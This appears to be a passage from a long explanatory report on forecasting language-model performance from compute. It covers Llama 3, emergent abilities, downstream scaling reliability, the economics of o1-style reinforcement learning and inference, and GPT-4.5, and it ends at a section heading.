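Meta reported that the method extrapolated over four orders of magnitude and "only slightly underestimates" the final score, but gave no number for the error. The large model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest pilot run, but only about 50 times as much as the largest model used to fit the S-shaped curve. ARC Challenge was also nearly too easy for a model of this size. After further training as an assistant, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.9 per cent and the 70-billion-parameter one 94.8. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, even a poor forecast of the loss gives a good forecast of the score. In the invented example, an error of 0.1 nats changes the score by about 2 points in the last row but 17 points in the middle.

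Meta used a similar method to choose the training text for Llama 3. For each candidate mix of text, it trained several small models and used their results to predict how a large model would do. These forecasts only had to rank the mixes correctly. Meta then trained a larger model on the best candidate as a check. The final mix contained about 50 per cent general knowledge, 25 per cent mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent computer code and 8 per cent text in other languages.

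*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) applies Meta's approach to an average of many tests. It fits a separate curve for each of 17 tasks, averages the predicted scores and scales the result up to a full set of 22. For a model left out of the fit, the predicted score was 0.3837 and the measured score 0.3865, with an uncertainty of 0.0015. This success is better documented than Meta's, but the model used only about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a thirty-thousandth of Llama 3's compute.

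### Abilities that small models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is absent in small models and present in large ones, and they collected dozens of examples. Typically, performance stays close to chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rises well above it. The table gives the scale at which some of these abilities first appeared among the models tested.

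| Ability | Model | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

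The Word in Context benchmark shows that scores that stay flat as models grow can be misleading. Neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla did better than chance when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suspected GPT-3's design was at fault and suggested a different kind of network. Google's PaLM then did better than chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

The thresholds for these abilities depend on how a model is trained. Special training to write out intermediate steps helped a 40-million-parameter model with eight-digit addition at 9 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 needed about 250 times as much compute for three-digit addition. Wei and colleagues also expected better data to lower the thresholds. Forecasting when an ability will appear therefore requires forecasting training methods too.

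In June 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized forecasts based on scaling in *AI scaling myths*, an essay on the blog AI Snake Oil. They pointed out that scaling laws describe only the fall in perplexity, another way of expressing the loss. Users care about what a model can do, and "emergence is not governed by any law-like behavior". Larger models had brought new abilities so far, but Narayanan and Kapoor saw no regularity that justified expecting more. They leaned towards the view that language models learn only tasks represented in their training data, in which case new abilities would stop appearing once the data covered all the tasks it ever would. They admitted that the evidence on this was incomplete.

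In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that an experiment can refute the claim that error falls as a power law of compute, but not the claim that new abilities will emerge, unless someone states which abilities and when. OpenAI's registered predictions for HumanEval met this standard, though only for a task that the small models could already do some of the time.

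### Jumps created by scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps reported in early work on emergence come from how researchers score the tests. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they held that all-or-nothing scores produce apparent jumps in models that improve smoothly and predictably on continuous measures.

Suppose a task has ten steps that must all be right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The chance of completing the task is then the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power.

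| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% |

Improving from 0.80 to 0.95 on each step raises success on the whole task from about 11 to 60 per cent. An earlier improvement from 0.50 to 0.70 would hardly have shown, and on a test of 100 such tasks the model at 0.50 would usually score zero. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that the jump looks sharper when researchers test only a few model sizes, because few points then fall on the steep part of the curve.

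Taking logarithms removes the jump, since the logarithm of the success rate is ten times the logarithm of the per-step accuracy. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval also uses logarithms. This only works if researchers can measure very low success rates, which is why OpenAI needed so many attempts at each problem and had to exclude the problems that its small models never solved.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and called it incomplete at best. They measured the loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were no better than chance. But they couldn't tell from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise. Emergence also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose among a few options, so a long chain of steps couldn't be the reason.

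Narayanan and Kapoor accept that emergent abilities would be predictable if researchers found a measure that changed smoothly, but they think such measures are hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills. There is also a practical objection, since a customer who needs all ten steps done correctly has little use for a model that gets only eight right. For that customer, the jump from 11 to 60 per cent is real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows it growing gradually.

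Some jumps remain under continuous scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests models at intervals during pretraining on two sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Performance began to improve only once the pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level. The same threshold appeared in accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves allowed for some genuine discontinuities.

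### The trouble with wrong answers

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found a further obstacle in multiple-choice tests. They tested five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve sets of questions, and traced how the model's raw probabilities for each question became a final score.

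The scaling laws predict the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. On a multiple-choice question, the model gets the mark only if this probability is higher than that of every wrong option. The wrong options can also become more probable as a model improves, so the probability of the correct answer can rise without improving the score.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
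| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of each of the other two | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 50% | 40% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer than the smaller one, 3.22 nats compared with 3.91, but gets the question wrong because it has learned that both answers are plausible without learning which is true.

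On ARC Challenge, the test that Meta used, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result on each question correlated with compute. For the log probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90 per cent of questions. For the correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, that figure fell to about 40 per cent, and for right-or-wrong marks it was lower still. The Brier score is continuous, but it was hardly more predictable than the share. A continuous measure is therefore not enough if it depends on the probabilities of wrong answers and nobody has forecast them.

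Schaeffer and colleagues' finding is compatible with Meta's result because they looked at individual questions, whereas Meta forecast the total, in which many of the irregularities cancel out. But their finding limits what a forecast total can be used for, since a developer may know roughly how many questions the next model will answer correctly without knowing which ones.

### How often test scores follow a regular curve

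The choice of ARC Challenge as the example matters because many tests scale less predictably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, did performance improve smoothly enough as loss fell to fit a simple curve. On the other 28, performance worsened with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

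Small changes in the set-up also affected the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, and three showed clearly different trends from one study to the other. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one study because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the irregular tasks might therefore look regular over a wider range, and 39 per cent is not a fixed rate for all tests. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments, which describes a predictable improvement across diverse tasks for each tenfold increase in training compute.

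Loss is a poor basis for comparing models trained on different text. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on web pages, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they measured it on computer code, one collection appeared much better. On another test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection appeared better.

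Pretraining loss is more closely related to capability when models are trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such models have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, design or training settings. This helps a developer choose between two designs, because the one with the lower loss should also be more capable. But the developer can't infer from the loss what either can do, since researchers may not know in advance which capabilities go with a loss that no model has reached.

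The same study found that poorly tuned pilot runs can fail to reveal a scaling law. With models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, no law was visible after testing 4 combinations of training settings at each size, and 16 were still too few. An accurate law required 256. Larger models were less sensitive to their settings, so light tuning mainly distorts the small-model end of the curve, as in Kaplan's experiments.

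### Ceilings, and forecasts during a run

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to predict something less exact, the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing results and tested about 2,000 more models. Most of the models were trained further after pretraining. For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, which was meant to lie above 98 per cent of the models' scores. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models released in the next.

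| Test | Estimated ceiling at 10^24 FLOP | Did the ceiling hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 70% | Yes |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 42% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56% | Yes |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% | Yes |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% | Drifted somewhat |
| MATH level 5 (hard mathematics problems) | 54% | No, it kept rising |

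For the first four tests, the share of later models under the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. This does not mean that the curves predicted scores to within 2 points. Even a flat ceiling that ignored compute came fairly close to the intended share, missing it by 3.6 points on average across all six tests, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues checked the ceilings only at levels of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so the results show that the curves were stable over time but not that they extend to larger models.

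The difference between mathematics and the other tests probably comes from training after pretraining. Models fresh from pretraining were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following, which left more room for better methods to raise those scores without more pretraining compute. A forecast based on pretraining compute alone would have been too low.

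The most accurate forecasts of individual scores use data from a training run that has already begun. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the records of 144 earlier runs. The network used a new model's scores over the first 20 per cent of its training, together with the model's probabilities for individual words, to predict its scores for the rest. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 points for S-shaped curves based on average loss, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curves the true future loss.

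The network's advantage varied by test. On HellaSwag its error was about 0.5 points, compared with 4 for the S-shaped curve, but on BoolQ it was 5.3 compared with 6.5. On families of models that neither method had seen, the error of the S-shaped curves was about four times as high as on new runs from familiar families, so curves fitted to one developer's models may mislead an outsider who applies them to another's. The network's forecasts span only a factor of five in compute, from the first fifth of a run to its end. They could help a company decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but they come too late to help it decide whether to buy the chips.

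### Which scores compute can forecast

The evidence supports forecasts of average scores on tests where the small models already do better than chance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work that fitted accuracy on such tests with a formula based directly on compute and containing only two constants. OpenAI's programming forecast covered a factor of a thousand in compute, and Meta's covered a factor of nearly four thousand, though Meta used larger models for part of that range. Neither company published the size of its error or a list of all the tests it had tried to forecast, so we can't tell from two reported successes how often the method works. For a single test chosen in advance, the results of Lourie, Hu and Cho suggest that an irregular trend is about as likely as a regular one, or more likely.

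Compute is a poor guide to a large model's scores when the small models are still guessing, because their scores do not show how much compute is needed before performance starts to rise. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to solve this by giving models hints of varying strength, so that small ones can answer some questions, and then inferring how the largest would do without hints. Reversals such as Hindsight Neglect are harder to handle, because the small models' scores show a clear trend that larger models do not follow. Mathematics scores are hard to predict for a different reason, since they depend heavily on training methods that improve from year to year.

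A company planning a model with ten times the compute can therefore make a useful forecast of its loss and a rough one of its average score on familiar knowledge tests. It cannot use the same curves to predict when a model will first be able to do a kind of work that all its current models fail at, though that prediction may be more valuable to an investor.

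## OpenAI's o1: scaling reinforcement learning and the computing spent on each answer

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 were about pretraining. With o1, OpenAI also used compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining and for producing each answer (inference compute). OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that performance improved smoothly as each increased, and that the constraints on this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining".

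### Learning from marked answers

The announcement gave few details of the training algorithm, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure, run mostly at Meta. The model receives 48 mathematics problems at a time and attempts each one 16 times, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A checker gives each attempt a mark of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The software then subtracts the problem's average mark from the mark for each attempt. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. Over thousands of rounds, the model learns to reason in ways that tend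 to end in correct answers, without being given written-out reasoning to copy.

If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore learns only from problems it solves some of the time. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that the model had solved in at least 90 per cent of attempts. As a model improves, its developer needs harder problems whose answers can still be checked.

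Pretraining has no such requirement, since it can use any text, and the model is tested on its prediction of every token. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens to receive a single score. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its earlier model without this training, and with o1-preview, the early version it released first.

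| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics for school students) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The largest gains were in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. On some language tasks, OpenAI's human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o. Further reinforcement learning brought more gains on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the next model, o3, reached a Codeforces rating of 2,724, compared with o1's 1,673, placing it above 99.8 per cent of competitors.

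### Two charts without numbers

The announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, one against training compute and one against inference compute. In both, the horizontal axis is logarithmic and the points lie close to a rising straight line. OpenAI left the numbers off these axes. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* infers that each covers a factor of almost exactly 100, and a labelled version that OpenAI later published confirms this. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33 to 66 per cent with training compute and from about 20 to 80 per cent with inference compute.

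A straight line on such a chart means that equal gains in accuracy require equal multiples of compute. For example, if raising accuracy from 20 to 50 per cent increases the cost of an answer from $1 to $10, raising it to 80 per cent increases the cost to about $100. Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that the straight line makes the result look better than it is, because the curve would flatten quickly on an ordinary axis. He made a similar complaint about pretraining in an earlier essay, "The Scaling Paradox".

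Without the numbers, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much compute either chart represents. A reader's comment on the forum post *o1 a technical primer* points out that the two scales are probably very different, since a company can spend tens of millions of dollars on training a model but not on each answer. It is also unclear which compute the training axis counts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, argues in *How far can reasoning models scale* that it must be reinforcement learning compute alone. If it were total compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing. A hundredfold increase on the chart may therefore have added very little to total training compute.

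The charts also lack a baseline. In the Forethought essay, Ord describes an experiment in which other researchers ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Those results also form a roughly straight line when plotted, between about 20 and 80 per cent. He guesses that o1 does better than such brute force, but the charts alone can't show it.

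OpenAI's other results give a better idea of how much inference compute can change a score. On AIME, o1 scored 74 per cent with one attempt per problem. Without any change to the model's parameters, taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83 per cent, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 per cent.

At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. The higher score depended on the contest's marking system to identify the correct program, a check that a customer with a new problem wouldn't have. The later o3 model scored 396 within the normal limit, so more training had replaced much of the advantage of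 extra submissions.

Spending more computing on each answer can make a model slow and expensive to use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports that o1-preview took 70 hours on 400 visual puzzles, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o. In its most expensive setting, o3 cost about $3,000 for a puzzle of this kind, which Ord estimates an untrained person would solve for $3.

### A curve with a ceiling

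Pretraining laws predict a loss, which falls towards a floor. The curves for reinforcement learning predict the share of problems solved, which rises towards a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues set out to find whether small runs could predict such a curve, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). They fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R the success rate, R₀ the success rate at the start and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula holds for one model and one set of training problems. Khatri and colleagues chose this S-shape because it gave more stable fits than a power law. Late in a run the two are nearly the same, since the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks approximately as C^−B.

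An invented example shows why the ceiling is hard to forecast. Two training methods both start at 20 per cent, with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 60 per cent and reaches half its gain at 10,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 100 per cent and reaches half its gain at 20,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
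| 10,000 | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 86.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 98.4% |

At 1,000 GPU-hours, a developer could not tell the methods apart. The early part of the curve depends only on the ratio of the total gain to C_mid^B, so many combinations of ceiling and speed fit it equally well.

This ceiling depends partly on the developer's method, unlike the irreducible loss in pretraining. In one of Khatri's experiments, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. The same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the method had improved. Allowing longer reasoning slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Some methods that did better in short runs fell behind in long ones.

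The main test used the 8-billion-parameter model and the best combination of methods, which Khatri and colleagues call ScaleRL. They trained the model for 100,000 GPU-hours, or about four days on a thousand chips, and fitted the curve to the first 50,000. The extrapolated curve closely matched the second half of the run. The extrapolation also held for a larger model when they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. Three repeat runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 percentage points for the ceiling.

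These forecasts are good, but they cover a short range. The main test extended the curve to twice the computing power, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss across a ten-thousandfold increase. Halfway through a run, the curve has usually begun to bend, which makes its ceiling easier to estimate. The success rate was measured on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate competition test, AIME 2024, also rose, but Khatri and colleagues leave open how well gains carry over to different kinds of work. Forecasting a company's next model would require a curve that held across several orders of magnitude of computing power and across models.

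The larger model surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include this work, ranks model size as the most important factor that Khatri and colleagues varied. Reinforcement learning therefore works better on a stronger starting model, so the earlier stage of training still matters.

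### Ord's case that the gains will become too expensive

Ord accepts that the gains from o1 and its successors are real. His argument is about their price. On OpenAI's charts, the line for training rises about half as steeply as the line for inference, so he concludes that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. (Going from 33 to 66 per cent for each factor of 100 would give a figure nearer 4,000 for a rise from 20 to 80. Ord rounds the slope to exactly half.)

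He checks this against later models. In a chart OpenAI published with o3, accuracy on AIME rose from about 26 to 88 per cent as reinforcement learning increased by four orders of magnitude. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much of this training as o1, and, as the rule predicts, o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance.

Longer reasoning also accounts for most of the improvement over models without this training. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separated the gain at a fixed answer length from the gain due to longer answers, which made up 82, 63 and 92 per cent of the total on three benchmarks. In one comparison between two of Anthropic's Claude models, the newer model's reasoning was about 30 times as long. Ord roughly estimated that reinforcement learning had raised the cost of training such a model by only about 1 per cent,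 but had made it 30 times as expensive to use at its full reasoning length.

More reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies had started with so little. The table follows Ord's reasoning, counting pretraining compute as 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute, before and after a tenfold increase | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
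| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI presented a chart suggesting its Grok 4 model had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In late 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. His essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* allowed for one more cheap scale-up of reinforcement learning, and the preprint a month later allowed for one or two.

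Ord also estimated how much more reinforcement learning compute it would take to match the improvement from one numbered GPT model to the next, each of which used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. Two earlier studies suggested that 1,000 times the inference compute gives the same gain as 100 times the training compute. By Ord's estimate, reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so the factor becomes a million, which he considers infeasible. This is by far the weakest step in his argument, because one of the two studies was about board games and the calculation assumes a fixed exchange rate between kinds of compute, while Khatri's results show that the return on reinforcement learning changes with the size of the model.

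In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord gave a more moderate forecast. He expected the contribution of extra compute to AI progress to fall by about half, with only a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027 onwards. Progress during 2026 therefore does little to test the forecast. He also acknowledged that a new way of using compute might appear when the current ones run out, as happened after pretraining.

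### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer answers, which add a cost every time the model is used. But it disputes how long this burden lasts. Developers can lower the cost by training smaller models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teaching models to reason more briefly, and running them more efficiently on better chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

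Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. That is equivalent to about fivefold a year, the lower end of Epoch AI's range. A task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $2,000 two years later at the lower end of the range, or $500 at the upper end.

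In the Forethought essay, Ord expected costs to fall about fourfold a year, so the two sides differ less on this point than their conclusions suggest. Epoch AI also concedes that its trend may be partly an artefact of benchmarks, on which small models that imitate large ones do unusually well. It accepts too that there may be a size below which a model can't do general work at all.

Epoch AI is more sceptical about the factor of 10,000. Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts without numbers, and better methods can change them. In Khatri's experiments, which used far less compute than o1 or o3, ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as that of an older method used by DeepSeek. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the budget. Ord's ratio may describe OpenAI's methods in 2024 and 2025 fairly well but be a poor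 guide to later ones. The ratio also can't capture everything reinforcement learning achieves, because, as Epoch AI notes, the earlier models couldn't do some tasks however long they reasoned.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right about costs because they track different quantities. Ord looks at the best performance available at a given date, and Epoch AI looks at the price of performance that already exists. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen very fast, but that much of the progress at the top came from more expensive models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* likewise predicts that, if current trends continue, the most capable models will become more expensive to use, while ordinary users move to smaller models that quickly catch up.

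Rising bills can also mean that models are doing bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this point and concludes that most recent progress probably does not come from unsustainable spending on inference. People also charge more for longer jobs, so a model becomes more expensive relative to a person only if its costs grow faster than the job does. A footnote in the essay predicts this for some work that is easy to check, where doubling the length of the task might take eight times the compute, while a person would charge about twice as much.

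### From a fixed cost to a cost per task

A simple example shows how the change affects a company's finances. Suppose two models do the same work equally well. Model A costs $1 billion to train and $0.01 per task to run. Model B costs $100 million to train but reasons for longer, so each task costs $0.10. After n tasks, the total costs are equal when

1,000,000,000 + 0.01n = 100,000,000 + 0.10n

which gives n = 10 billion.

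| Tasks | Total cost of A | Total cost of B | Cost per task, A | Cost per task, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1.01 billion | $0.20 billion | $1.01 | $0.20 |
| 10 billion | $1.10 billion | $1.10 billion | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| 100 billion | $2.00 billion | $10.10 billion | $0.02 | $0.10 |

A service that handles 100 million tasks a day would pass the break-even point in 100 days. Spending heavily on training to shorten each answer is therefore worthwhile for a popular product. A company with a specialised product would spend less if it ran a less expensive model for longer on each task. Model B is also safer if demand is uncertain, because most of its cost comes only when customers use it. A company that trained model A and attracted only a billion tasks would have spent five times as much as it needed to.

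The fall in inference prices that Epoch AI describes favours model B. If the running costs of both models dropped to a fifth, the difference per task would shrink from 9 cents to 1.8 cents. The money for training A would already have been spent, so the break-even point would rise to 50 billion tasks.

### What a forecast now has to include

Total training compute leaves out much of what determines the performance of a model like o1. A forecaster also needs to know how the developer divided training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which training problems it used, and how much compute the user will pay for on each task. A score such as o1's 74 or 93 per cent on AIME means little without the inference budget used to achieve it. Laws that classify models by training compute also miss these factors.

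No published formula yet shows how best to divide a budget among these three kinds of compute, as Hoffmann's did for parameters and text. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a law that combines pretraining, model size and reinforcement learning data. Ord suggests that a developer might divide its compute 3:1:2 between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, but only as an illustration. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) addresses the narrower question of how best to scale the compute that a model uses to produce its attempts during reinforcement learning.

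Outsiders who count chips also have to estimate how many will be used to run models. In an October 2026 report for Epoch AI, Jason Li estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could be enough to run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. The same chips could run fewer copies with more compute for each, so a forecast of the number of AI workers also depends on how much compute each one needs.

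Benchmarks may also lead forecasters to overestimate what models can do. Ord notes that developers can apply reinforcement learning only where they can check the results, and that they apply it mainly to skills the industry cares about. Benchmarks consist largely of such tasks, so a model's scores are a less reliable guide than they used to be to its ability to do work that nobody has turned into a test.

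## GPT-4.5 and the loss figures published in 2026: whether larger pretraining still helps

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, and it was a test of whether larger pretraining runs were still worth the money. It cost far more to use than OpenAI's other models and did worse than a small reasoning model in mathematics and programming. OpenAI withdrew it from its developer API less than five months later. By then, several prominent researchers were arguing that the gains from pretraining were running out. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models going back to 2022 and 2023, which allow a partial check of that claim.

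### GPT-4.5's scores and price

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees did not find it reliably better at tasks such as programming. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, without saying how much compute it had used. The usual figure, ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher with early access to the model. He wrote on the day of release that each increase of 0.5 in the version number had meant roughly ten times the compute.

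OpenAI's announcement compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model that it had released four weeks earlier.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

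GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on all four tests. It was especially strong on obscure facts, which a larger network has more room to store. But o3-mini, which answered far fewer factual questions correctly, scored much higher than GPT-4.5 on problems where step-by-step work helps.

GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that on 14 July it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. It offered GPT-4.1 as a replacement, which it said was as good or better at many tasks and much cheaper.

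OpenAI's team judged GPT-4.5 mainly by its loss. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre training GPT 4 5*, they distrusted public tests because training text often contains the same questions or close variants. Instead, they measured loss on text that OpenAI keeps out of training, including the company's own code repository. Outsiders could not see those results, so they judged the model by its test scores and price.

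In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, released in August, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It explained that OpenAI could get more for its money by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model, and that doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have been slow and expensive. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute again.

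### What Sutskever, Marcus and LeCun concluded

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, said that pretraining "as we know it" would end, because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. In *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, Lee's co-host, Dean Ball, took Sutskever to mean that pretraining was at or near its end. Lambert, who led post-training at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, emphasized the words "as we know it." He thought Sutskever was talking about the kind of pretraining that developers could scale up quickly by using more of the internet.

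The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued since 2022 that scaling laws, unlike the law of gravity, are observations that may stop holding. He took the reports about Orion as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns. He thought more scale would not fix the models' false statements and unreliable reasoning, and that developers would have to combine the models with explicit symbolic methods.

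Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that scaling up language models would never produce human-level intelligence, because learning to predict text does not give a system a working model of the physical world.

A falling loss would be evidence against the claim that pretraining has stopped improving models. It has little bearing on LeCun's claim, because a model could keep getting better at predicting text without ever acquiring the abilities he has in mind.

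### OpenAI's loss figures

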